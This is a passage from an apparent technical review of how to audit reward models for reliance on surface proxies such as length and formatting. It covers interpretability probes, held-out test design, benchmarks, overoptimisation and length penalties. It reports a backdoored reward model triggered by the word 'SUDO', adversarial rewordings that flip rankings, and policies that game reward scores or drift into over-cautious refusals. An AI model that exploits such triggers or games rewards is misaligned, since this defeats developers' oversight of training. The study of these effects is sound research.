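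The neurons that CIRM selected were mostly in the early layers, which Shinoda and colleagues interpret as where reward models encode the signals they exploit. But any network that processes text has to detect exclamation marks and line breaks early on. CIRM selects neurons by their correlation with a feature, so it shows where the feature is readable. Editing the early and late groups separately and comparing the effects on the score would better test where the model uses the feature.

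### Finding features nobody listed

Probes and CIRM can find only the features that a tester thought of. A sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidates without any labels. It is a small network that rewrites the activations h as a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero for any given text, and then rebuilds h from that list. Training minimises

loss = (error in rebuilding h)² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

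where the entries can't be negative and λ sets how strongly the loss favours zeros. Because only a few entries can be active at once, each tends to stand for something fairly specific, such as legal language or the end of a list. The tester reads the texts that activate an entry most strongly and guesses its meaning. If the autoencoder reads the last layer, each entry adds its value times w·d to the score, where d is the direction the entry contributes when the network rebuilds h. An entry with a value of 5 and w·d = 0.1 adds half a point. Sorting the entries by this amount gives a list of what raised the score.

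One published method, SteerRM, starts with a suspected proxy, Markdown, and suppresses the autoencoder entries for it. *Patterning in Practice* compares its own results with SteerRM's. On one reward model, SteerRM raised accuracy by 10.3 points where style favoured the wrong answer and lowered it by 5.5 points where style favoured the right one.

#### Detecting flipped rankings

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* uses autoencoders to find what changes inside a model when an edit reverses its ranking of two answers. The study trained autoencoders with 16,384 entries on four reward models, two of them from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, and tried three kinds of edit. In the first, GPT-4o reworded both answers at the words that affected the scores most, for up to 15 rounds or until the ranking flipped. The second added a warning to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one.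 The third put the trigger word "SUDO" in the prompt of a model that had been deliberately corrupted to respond to it.

On HH-RLHF pairs that Skywork's Llama model had ranked correctly, rewording flipped 41% of the rankings and the added phrases flipped 36%. The trigger flipped 92.5% of the corrupted model's rankings. The rewordings came from a determined search, so ordinary paraphrases would flip fewer rankings. The added phrases are not neutral, since a reader could reasonably mark down an answer that ends with "Warning: This response may be harmful or misleading".

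A classifier given the autoencoder entries could tell reworded pairs whose ranking had flipped from the original pairs 94.6% of the time, compared with 50.9% for the same classifier on the raw activations. The comparison does not include reworded pairs that kept their ranking, so the classifier may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's prose instead of an unstable ranking. Accuracy dropped to 72.5% when Claude did the rewording, which is consistent with that explanation, though it was still well above chance.

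The study then tested two methods for restoring the flipped rankings. Steering suppresses the 200 entries that the edits raised most, and a learned correction adds a weighted sum of all the entries to the score. The table gives the results for Skywork's Llama model on HH-RLHF.

| Method | Reworded: flips restored | Reworded: originals still right | Added phrases: flips restored | Added phrases: originals still right |
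|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, raw activations | 8.0% | 93.2% | 10.3% | 86.5% |
| Steering, autoencoder | 29.5% | 85.8% | 25.2% | 83.9% |
| Learned correction, autoencoder | 20.5% | 93.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |

The "restored" columns include only pairs that started out wrong, and the "still right" columns include only pairs that started out right. The learned correction worked well against the added phrases, and it still restored 68.7% of the flips when the phrases were new. Neither method did much against rewording. Steering also cut the RewardBench 2 accuracy of a smaller Skywork model from 83.0% to about 60%.

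The most useful experiment in the study is a control in which the researchers suppressed 200 random entries in the corrupted model instead of the selected ones. For the trigger word, suppressing the selected entries restored 95.1% of the rankings, compared with 14.1% for random entries. The figures were 50.4% and 27.0% for the added phrases, and 35.4% and 34.8% for rewording. The researchers conclude that rankings are unstable because the model relies too heavily on a set of unstable features. The control supports this for triggers and stock phrases, but not for rewording, where suppressing the selected entries helped about as much as suppressing random ones.

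#### Evidence against autoencoders

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes work better when trained on autoencoder entries than on raw activations. They used two ordinary language models and 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they used validation data to pick the best of several probing methods, once with autoencoder probes among the options and once without. Including autoencoder probes slightly lowered average performance. These probes didn't help when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were noisy, and they often performed worse than the other probes when the test text differed from the training text.

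Some of the earlier enthusiasm for autoencoder probes seems to have come from weak comparisons. Autoencoder probes that combined information from every token beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of the tasks Kantamneni and colleagues tried. When the ordinary probes could also combine tokens sensibly, the share fell to 8.7%. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* may have the same weakness. It averages the raw activations over all of an answer's tokens, which can dilute a signal that only a few tokens carry, and its extra baselines don't fix this.

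The labels that people or language models give entries can also mislead. One entry looked like a detector for mentions of living rooms and had an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the text into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, because the entry responded mainly to the English phrase.

Autoencoders did find a real shortcut in a set of human and ChatGPT texts. The feature that best separated the two responded to punctuation, which revealed that the ChatGPT texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. But the researchers found the same shortcut with logistic regression on the raw activations, by running it over a large collection of text and looking at the tokens it responded to most. For a quality model, it makes sense to try that simpler method first. These results concern probing in language models, so autoencoders may still be better for interventions on reward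 models.

### Tracing a preference back to the training pairs

Activations show what the model computes from an answer, while susceptibilities connect its behaviour to the training data that produced it. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues used susceptibilities to choose the weights for retraining their Gemma reward model.

The method starts from the trained model and samples many slightly different versions of its weights that still fit the training data well. For each version, it records the loss on a benchmark split, such as the RM-Bench pairs where style favours the wrong answer, and the loss on each training pair. Then

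susceptibility = −covariance( benchmark loss, loss on the training pair − average training loss )

Suppose four versions have losses on one training pair that differ from the average by −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and benchmark losses of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2. The two losses rise together, with a covariance of 0.025, so the susceptibility is −0.025. The minus sign means that giving this pair more weight should lower the benchmark loss. This estimate requires no retraining, but it holds only for small changes in weight.

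Wang and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for 74,508 preference pairs and solved for the weights that should shift accuracy from the Easy pairs to the Hard ones. About 5% of the pairs got a negative weight, and for those they swapped the chosen and rejected answers.

Pairs tended to get lower weights the more words the chosen answer had relative to the rejected one (correlation −0.23). Lists and headings correlated more weakly with weight, and these correlations nearly vanished among pairs of similar length. So although RM-Bench varies both length and Markdown, the correction acted on length and had little separate effect on formatting.

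A correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the weights. To see whether the rest mattered, the researchers tried reweighting by length alone. This overcorrected, leaving the model more accurate on the Hard pairs than on the Easy ones, and reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2 much more than the susceptibility-based weights did. This suggests that susceptibilities identify which length differences are misleading. The comparison is incomplete because the researchers gave the length-only weights the same overall scale as the susceptibility-based ones, and a gentler length correction might have overcorrected less.

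Their own method had a serious side effect. On harmless questions that sound alarming, accuracy on the Easy pairs fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. They found 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer had beaten a short refusal, and an ablation confirmed that this small group explained much of the fall. The longer answers in those pairs were better for good reason, and pushing against length had weakened what the model learned from them. A second version, which set separate targets for each subject, gained less on Hard (10.2 points) and lost more on RewardBench 2 (4.3 points), but it improved overall RM-Bench accuracy by 1.7 points.

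An overall accuracy score would have shown neither what caused the side effect nor which pairs to change. But the method needs a benchmark to define the fault, so it can't detect a bias that the benchmark doesn't measure.

### Telling a missing signal from an unused one

Examining a model's internal representations is probably most useful after the model has failed a behavioural test. Suppose a reward model prefers long wrong answers to short right ones. The tester can train a probe for correctness on pairs with matched styles, then try it on the stress pairs. If the probe is right on 85% of them and the reward model's score is right on 40%, the activations contain the signal and the head gives it too little weight. The tester can then keep the language model fixed, refit only w on balanced pairs, and see whether accuracy on new stress pairs rises. If the probe does no better than guessing,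 refitting the head is unlikely to help, and the model may need more ability or different training.

Like the reward model, the probe for correctness learns from labelled pairs and can pick up a surface proxy of its own, as the punctuation example shows. It therefore has to be tested on the stress pairs before anyone relies on it.

These methods require the model's weights, so behavioural tests are the only option for a judge available only through a company's interface. Even with full access, editing the activations can put the model into a state that no real answer would produce. A finding from inside the model is therefore most convincing when a matching change to the text moves the score in the same direction.

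## Choosing held-out data on which the proxy no longer works

A random hold-out keeps the training data's correlation between surface features and quality, because the same models wrote the answers in both sets and the same people labelled them. A held-out set can expose a surface proxy only if its pairs differ from the training pairs in a way that breaks this correlation.

### Equal on ordinary data, different under stress

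D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) made the general case against relying on ordinary held-out accuracy in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. These models may have learned different rules, and their held-out accuracy gives no reason to prefer one of them. McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT runs had already shown this for one language task. D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing, genomics and predictions from health records.

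In one experiment, researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the ordinary images hardly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Other changes to the images separated the classifiers much less. On brightened images, for example, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

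They also trained ten classifiers to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs. Two of these had almost identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different calibration on a fifth.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a fault that every model learns from the data. In one published case of such a fault, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous, and a classifier learned to rely on the marks. Any model that minimised its error on those images would have used them.

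A developer can tell the two problems apart by training several quality models with different seeds. If they all fail the new test in the same way, the training data probably teach the proxy and need to change. If their results vary widely, one of the runs may be good enough to keep. The developer needs fresh pairs to confirm this, because a run picked for its high score probably owes some of that score to luck.

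### What to change

| What changes | Proxy it can expose | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the answers | The style of one model family | Habits that most models share, such as long answers with headings |
| Subject | Cues tied to one kind of task, such as a boxed answer | General preferences for length or a confident tone |
| Raters | The tastes of one group of labellers | Tastes that both groups share |
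| Period | Memorised prompts, dated phrases and topics | Habits that have lasted |
| Direction of the surface correlation | The feature that the tester reverses | Features that nobody listed |

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to vary the writers of the held-out answers. In the study, reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu (an open model family from AllenAI) ranked eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Each group of reward models ranked its own family's answers slightly higher than the other groups did, regardless of its training data. A reward model therefore has an unfair advantage if most of the good answers in a test come from its own family. The most demanding new writer is a policy trained against the quality model, and it needs a separate test.

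Held-out data on a different subject can reveal large failures. *VERA* (2026) studies judges that developers periodically retrain on new preferences. An 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2's safety questions fell from 81.4% to 50.4% after retraining on data with no safety objective (guessing gives 25%). A random hold-out from the new training data would probably have missed this. But the drop doesn't show that the judge learned a surface proxy, since it may have lost some of its earlier ability to judge safety.

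If new raters follow different instructions, a lower score may mean only that the definition of quality has changed. Personalized RewardBench, one of the newer tests listed in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), changes the definition deliberately. It checks whether a reward model can follow one user's criteria when the answers are of similar overall quality. Expert raters are still needed to test for tastes that most people share, such as a preference for assertive answers.

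Newer data usually have new writers, topics and prompts, so a fall in accuracy is hard to attribute to any one of them. Some answers may also have become wrong since the training data were collected. Reversing the surface correlation, as the Hard pairs in RM-Bench do, gives a much clearer result, but only for the features that the tester thought to reverse.

It is best to change one property of the data at a time when diagnosing what the model relies on. To estimate how the model will perform in use, the tester can change everything that will differ in that setting. In both cases, running the surface-only baseline on the old and new pairs shows whether the link between the proxy and quality has weakened. If "longer answer wins" scores 68% on the old pairs and 67% on the new ones, the new pairs test reliance on length no better than the old ones did.

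### Answers that someone can check

A unit test runs a program on inputs with known results, and the program passes or fails regardless of how tidy the code looks. Verified facts and maths problems with known answers also provide labels that don't depend on anyone's taste. Such labels can reveal a proxy that all human raters share.

These labels still contain mistakes, since unit tests can miss bugs. Malik and colleagues found that automatic checks of maths answers made errors with rounding and units, so they checked every maths question by hand.

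The larger doubt is whether a good result carries over to open-ended quality. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, point out that general conversation has no equivalent of a known answer. A quality model might judge maths answers by solving the problem, but still judge essays by length because they have no solution to work out. Skill at checking also varies by task. In Malik and colleagues' results, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8% on maths and the best Skywork model scored 77.6%, but on spotting answers that had drifted from the question, Gemini scored 80.5% and the Skywork model scored 98.4%.

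Some evidence suggests that performance on one kind of data carries over to another. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced PPE, a benchmark with one set of pairs labelled by users' votes and another built from questions with known answers. Malik and colleagues ran 17 of their own reward models on both sets and found a correlation of 0.93 between the scores. However, the models varied widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation. Users may also have favoured long or confident answers when voting.

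Good results on checkable tasks are therefore strong evidence only for similar tasks. A tester can extend this evidence a little by putting checkable facts into open-ended answers. For example, two equally pleasant travel plans could differ only in whether the museum is open on the day of the visit.

### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder than the original RewardBench and less exposed to earlier training data. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unreleased questions people had asked chatbots. The researchers also checked that the prompts did not overlap with 20 common language-model tests. People wrote some of the answers, and 20 models generated the rest.

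For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. The table shows the six parts of the benchmark and the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model in the paper.

| Part | Prompts | Fault in the bad answers | Check on the labels | Skywork's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors | Two language models had to agree | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program, then people | 66.3% |
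| Maths | 183 | Wrong result | Majority vote among models, then people | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | They comply or refuse when they shouldn't | Written criteria, then people | 96.7% |
| Focus | 495 | They drift from the question | People checked the method, not every item | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong answer to a question with several right ones | People | 81.2% |

The average is 84.1%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, partly because picking the best of four answers is harder than picking the better of two. A model that ranks 95% of pairs correctly would pick the best of four about 86% of the time if its errors were independent (0.95³).

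Ties asks questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should exceed the gaps among the right answers. This penalises arbitrary preferences, though *VERA* cautions that some studies score Ties differently. The more recent *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) leaves out Ties and reports 86.8% on the other five parts for a judge based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Skywork averages 84.7% on those parts, though on somewhat more questions.

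Some of the wrong answers in the factuality part contain a model's own mistakes, while others come from models instructed to make subtle errors. Reward models were worse at spotting the natural mistakes, so a test that contains only planted errors will probably overstate how well a model detects real ones.

#### How well the scores predict results

Malik and colleagues first tested answer selection. A small Tulu model wrote 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests, and 113 reward models each selected the answer they scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the accuracy of its selections was 0.87. This is much firmer evidence than RM-Bench's correlation with trained policies, which came from only four reward models. But most of the seven tests have checkable answers, so the result is weaker evidence about essays or advice.

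In training, by contrast, a higher benchmark score brought little benefit above a modest level. The researchers used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement-learning method. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained by DPO.

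A mismatch between the reward model and the policy mattered more. Reward models often failed to improve the policy when the two were built on different starting models, even if the reward models had top benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model, instead of using the finished reward model.

### When the best answer depends on the request

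A model that always prefers formal or detailed answers can do well when good answers tend to have that style. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a test on which no fixed preference can succeed.

For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four prompts, each with a different answer as the best one. In one set about armed robbery, the terse, formal answer is best for a request for a precise legal definition, and the casual, wordy one is best for a request for a talk to teenagers. Two paraphrases of each prompt bring the total to 13,164.

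Each answer is best for one prompt and worse for the other three, so if there are no ties, a scorer that ignored the prompt would rank exactly half the pairs correctly and pick the best answer a quarter of the time. This holds for any fixed preference, including ones nobody has thought of.

Among 24 model configurations, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B did best on pairs, at 70.0%. It picked the best of four answers 49.2% of the time, just below the top result of 49.3% from Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model that ranked all four at once. But Skywork's full ranking stayed the same across all three wordings of a prompt 58.0% of the time, compared with 16.3% for Qwen3-235B.

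These models clearly use the prompt, but they often miss the style it asks for. It is hard to say how much better they could do, because Zhou and Li don't report how often people would choose the intended answer. Language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, and people inspected only 20% of the tasks, so some errors may come from prompts that suit two answers equally well. Skywork's pair accuracy was lowest in reasoning (65.9%), where the researchers suspect that correct solutions leave less room for differences in style.

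### Social bias that the benchmark score misses

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) turned existing tests of safety, morality, ethics and social stereotypes into pairs and ran 27 models on them. They could compare the results with scores on the original RewardBench for 24 of the models.

Models with higher RewardBench scores were usually more accurate on safety, morality and ethics (rank correlation 0.80). They also avoided racial stereotypes (0.56) and religious ones (0.52) more often. For gender stereotypes the correlation was −0.37, but chat models trained by DPO, which were close to neutral, lowered it. Among the 13 dedicated reward models the correlation was 0.18, which is compatible with no relationship, so the negative figure doesn't show that better reward models are more sexist.

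An average over several kinds of stereotype can also hide bias. The table shows how often a 2024 Skywork model preferred a sentence that contradicted a stereotype over one that followed it. The percentages are converted from the log-odds in the paper.

| Stereotype | Pairs | Preferred the sentence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
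| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The overall figure looks neutral only because the biases cancel. (With just 78 pairs, the result for religion could be chance.)

Two tests of the same bias can also give different results. ArmoRM showed almost no preference when only the pronoun in a sentence changed, but it preferred the gender stereotype in about two-thirds of the pairs in the other test. Avoiding stereotypes can also become a proxy. Of the five models the researchers studied closely, InternLM2-7B avoided stereotypes most, and it preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant but stereotypical one 56% of the time.

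The wording of the prompt had a large effect on some results. One model scored 39.4% on a set of everyday moral judgements with the original prompt and 99.6% when the prompt stated what to look for. A tester should therefore try a second wording before attributing a low score on new data to the model.

### What expert agreement does to a score

Suppose a quality model ranks 82% of pairs correctly when the answers come from familiar generators, but only 64% when they come from new ones. Two experts judge the new pairs independently, and one expert's choices serve as the labels. The other expert agrees with those labels 85% of the time, so the model is 21 points worse than an expert, which is a serious failure. If the accuracy of always picking the longer answer also fell sharply on the new pairs, the model's reliance on length would be a plausible explanation.

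Now suppose that the experts agree on only 66% of the new pairs. The model's 64% is then close to what another expert would score. With 500 pairs, the standard error of the model's accuracy is about 2 points, so the difference could be due to chance. If the experts agreed on 85% of the familiar pairs, their agreement fell by 19 points and the model's accuracy fell by 18, so there is no sign that the new generators affected the model more than the experts.

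People often treat the agreement rate as the highest possible score, but a perfect model can beat it. Suppose every pair has a better answer and each expert finds it with probability q, independently of the others. Then

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

A perfect model would match the label whenever the expert was right, so it would score q. If the model itself finds the better answer with probability a, it will score

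score = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

| | Experts agree 85% | Experts agree 66% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect model's score (q) | 92% | 78% |
| Another expert's score | 85% | 66% |
| Tested model's score | 64% | 64% |
| Tested model's implied true accuracy (a) | 67% | 75% |

Experts rarely err at the same rate on every pair. At the other extreme, they might all agree on some pairs and split evenly on the rest. No model could then expect to beat the agreement rate. The ceiling for the second set therefore lies between 66% and 78%. If experts split evenly on the unclear pairs, a score of 64% would mean that the model got about 94% of the clear ones right.

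The set with low agreement is too noisy to show whether the model uses a proxy. Collecting five judgements per pair and using the majority would reduce the noise. If each expert is right 78% of the time, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. The tester can also report accuracy separately on the pairs where all five agree.

Collecting more judgements helps less when people disagree because they want different things. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of only about 63% between annotators on HH-RLHF and argue that much of such disagreement is systematic. In that case, a majority vote would show which preference is more common, and the tester may need a narrower definition of quality.

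### Keeping the set informative

The tester should fix the definition of quality, the pairs and the pass mark before training starts. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to call the pairs that the model gets wrong "unfair" and drop them.

The set should stay private, because even a few public examples can change scores a lot. Yue and colleagues used 100 questions from each part of RewardBench 2 to develop written guidance for their judge. On the remaining questions, the guidance raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 68.3% to 86.8%. Some of this gain may come from better judgement, since the method also raised scores on other benchmarks. But these questions were a random hold-out from the same benchmark, so the guidance could also exploit how the benchmark's makers built the answers and what they counted as safe.

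Developers can overfit a held-out set without training on it. Suppose they test 20 versions of a model on 500 pairs, and every version has a true accuracy of 70%. The best of the 20 will score about 74% by luck if their errors are independent. Malik and colleagues saw a possible sign of such overfitting in the original RewardBench. Scores on it correlated less closely with scores on RewardBench 2 for outside models than for reward models the team had trained.

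Once a set has guided development, the final test needs new pairs. Running a few unchanged models on both the old and new sets shows how much harder the new one is, so that a change in difficulty isn't mistaken for a change in the model.

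## Testing the model while answers are optimised against it

A fixed test set contains answers collected before the quality model could influence them. In use, the model affects which answers appear. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of many drafts, or trains a policy to raise the score, ends up with answers that the model scores highly, including those it scores too highly. The policy that earned perfect scores from a process reward model by repeating one harmless opening sentence produced such an answer, which few test sets would have contained.

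A quality model can pass every test on the fixed set of prompts and answers (the audit distribution) and still fail on the answers a policy writes after being optimised against that quality model (the policy-induced distribution).

### How selection finds the errors

Best-of-N selection is the simplest way to optimise against a quality model. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the quality model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one.

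Suppose a reward model gives 2 points to a right answer and adds 0.2 points for every 100 words beyond 200. This preference for length is weak, since 100 extra words give the longer of two equally good answers only a 55% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry model. Half of the policy's answers are right and 49% are wrong, all about 200 words long. The remaining 1% are wrong answers that are 1,500 words long and score 2.6 points.

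If a tester pairs right answers with wrong ones at random, the reward model ranks 98% of the pairs correctly. Best-of-N selection gives these results:

| Answers to choose from (N) | Chosen answer is right | Chosen answer rambles | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 1.03 |
| 4 | 90% | 4% | 1.91 |
| 16 | 85% | 15% | 2.09 |
| 64 | 53% | 47% | 2.28 |
| 256 | 8% | 92% | 2.55 |

The reward model is very useful for choosing among four answers but harmful for choosing among 256, because the larger set nearly always includes a rambling answer that gets the highest score. The average score of the chosen answers keeps rising as the number of options grows, so a developer who watched only the score would think the answers were steadily improving.

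Training can have the same effect. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy, with a weight β. The ideal result of such training is a policy in which

new share of an answer ∝ starting share × exp(score / β)

In the example, a β of 0.5 gives a policy that is right 92% of the time and rambles 6% of the time. Lowering β to 0.1 allows more drift, and the policy then rambles 89% of the time.

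### Overoptimisation

Researchers call this rise and fall overoptimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it by letting one "gold" reward model stand in for true quality and optimising a policy against other reward models that had learned from its labels. The gold score rose and then fell as optimisation went on. For reinforcement learning, a simple formula fitted the gain:

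gain in gold score = d(a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has drifted, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak gain for different sizes.

More preference data seems to raise the peak gain slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and fitted the peak gain to a constant plus a multiple of √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies M by 500 but raises √(log M) by only 40%.

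Overoptimisation also occurs in DPO and similar methods, even though they use no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that adding a length correction did not reduce it and might have made it worse. GPT-4 judged the answers in that study, and its judgements may have had their own biases.

### When a correction moves the problem

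Developers usually try to correct a reward model that favours length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues argue that correcting one bias can lead the policy to exploit another.

The framework starts with a list of surface features, such as length, stated confidence and sycophancy. A feature is spurious if the average true quality of an answer does not depend on it once the prompt and the other listed features are known. By this definition, length is not spurious if it contributes even a little to quality. The framework therefore ignores shifts towards partly useful features, so it probably undercounts substitution.

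A model's linear reliance on the features is the set of weights in the best linear prediction of its score:

score ≈ g₁ × length + g₂ × confidence + g₃ × sycophancy + …

The simplest correction for length subtracts g₁ × length from every score. Because the weights minimise the average squared error on the audit distribution, refitting them to the corrected scores on the same data always gives a weight of exactly zero on length and leaves the others unchanged. Passing this check is therefore no evidence of how a policy will respond to the corrected score.

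To classify the real outcome, Lamparth and colleagues compare a policy optimised for the corrected score with one optimised for the original:

| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Does not change | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

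The outcome can also depend on the audit distribution used to estimate g₁. A correction based on human labels may succeed where one based on a language model's labels fails.

### Why a fixed test cannot identify the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can always distinguish success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. They construct cases that look identical in the audit but turn out differently after training.

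This example uses three features, length, confidence and correctness, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. True quality equals correctness. The reward model's score is the sum of all three features, and the corrected score leaves out length. The features are uncorrelated in the audit data.

Now train four starting policies whose answers differ only in how length goes together with the other two features. With bell-shaped distributions and β = 1, rewarding length raises the average of any other feature by that feature's correlation with length. Removing length from the score takes that increase away again:

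| Starting policy | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit answers, both sets of scores and the true quality are the same in all four cases, so any statistic computed from them is also the same, including ranking accuracy and accuracy on style-controlled pairs. More audit data of the same kind would not help tell the cases apart.

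The definition of substitution is broad enough to include Policy C, whose confidence falls after the correction. Most people would not call that moving pressure onto confidence. If Policy C's first correlation were −0.5, its confidence would rise by 0.5 instead, and the proof would still work.

The theorem shows that outcomes can differ even when audit results are identical, but it does not establish how often this happens. The construction relies on starting policies that differ from the audit distribution. If the audit answers came from the starting policy and β were known, a tester could weight each answer by exp(score / β) to estimate the result of training. That estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely writes, such as the rambling ones in the earlier example.

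A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test partly predicts how well it works when policies are optimised against it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, optimised policies against ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the quality of the results was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. A fixed test can therefore help a developer choose which models to test further, but models with similar accuracy still gave substantially different results.

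Ranking tests also miss changes of scale. Doubling every score leaves every ranking the same, but in training it has the same effect as halving β. A correction can accidentally change the spread of the scores.

A second theorem shows that the tester can determine the outcome by knowing the true quality and the spurious features of the answers from both optimised policies. This is nearly true by definition, since those quantities define the outcomes, but testers can use the theorem to decide what to measure.

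### A length penalty that reduced factual accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested the idea by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that did well on RM-Bench. They subtracted a length penalty from the reward:

reward = reward model's score − λ × number of tokens / 100

They trained four policies with different random seeds at each of three values of λ (0, 4 and 8). Training used 600 steps of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options. For TriviaQA, the policy's output also included an estimate of how likely its answer was to be right.

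| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of confidence for correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the training a success, even though TriviaQA accuracy had fallen by 15 points. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence about where they started, so the penalty caused the damage.

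The evidence that optimisation pressure shifted to confidence is weaker. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points between λ = 0 and λ = 8, but 15 of those points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution, but they did not test whether the reward model favoured confident wording in the policy's own answers or measure refusals. Some of the accuracy loss may be overcorrection.

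The strongest penalty was also severe. Answers at λ = 8 averaged 34 fewer tokens than at λ = 0, which reduced the penalty by 2.7 points. A 2.7-point lead in the reward model's score would mean a 94% chance of winning a comparison. At λ = 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to be clear with four seeds. Even at λ = 8, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy ran from 29% to 52%. The experiment shows that a length penalty can do serious harm that the usual checks miss, but a milder penalty might have done little harm.

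Two findings cited by Lamparth and colleagues make it more plausible that a policy that can no longer gain from length will exploit another fault instead. Miao and colleagues (2025) found that policies trained with the same kind of penalty still got worse late in training, this time by refusing too cautiously. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) audited the same Skywork model and found that it rewarded 10 of 17 candidate features that a language model judged unfavourably. One was a made-up quotation attributed to a named official.

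Sycophancy did not change significantly in the experiment, but there is some reason to keep measuring it, because a length penalty might favour replies that endorse a person's behaviour. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight language models to people who had described a dispute online and whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. After adjusting for the model and the post, replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. However, when the models gave a separate yes-or-no verdict, taking the person's side was not reliably linked to reply length.

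### Two published length corrections under best-of-64

Lamparth and colleagues next tested two published corrections on the five reward models from Fein and colleagues' experiments. One was the projection method, which removes a length direction from the activations. The other, from Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve of score against length across all answers and subtracts it from the scores.

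Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. On 512 held-out AlpacaEval prompts, the curve method reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all the answers were pooled. Within the 64 answers to a single prompt, the only answers that best-of-64 compares, the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

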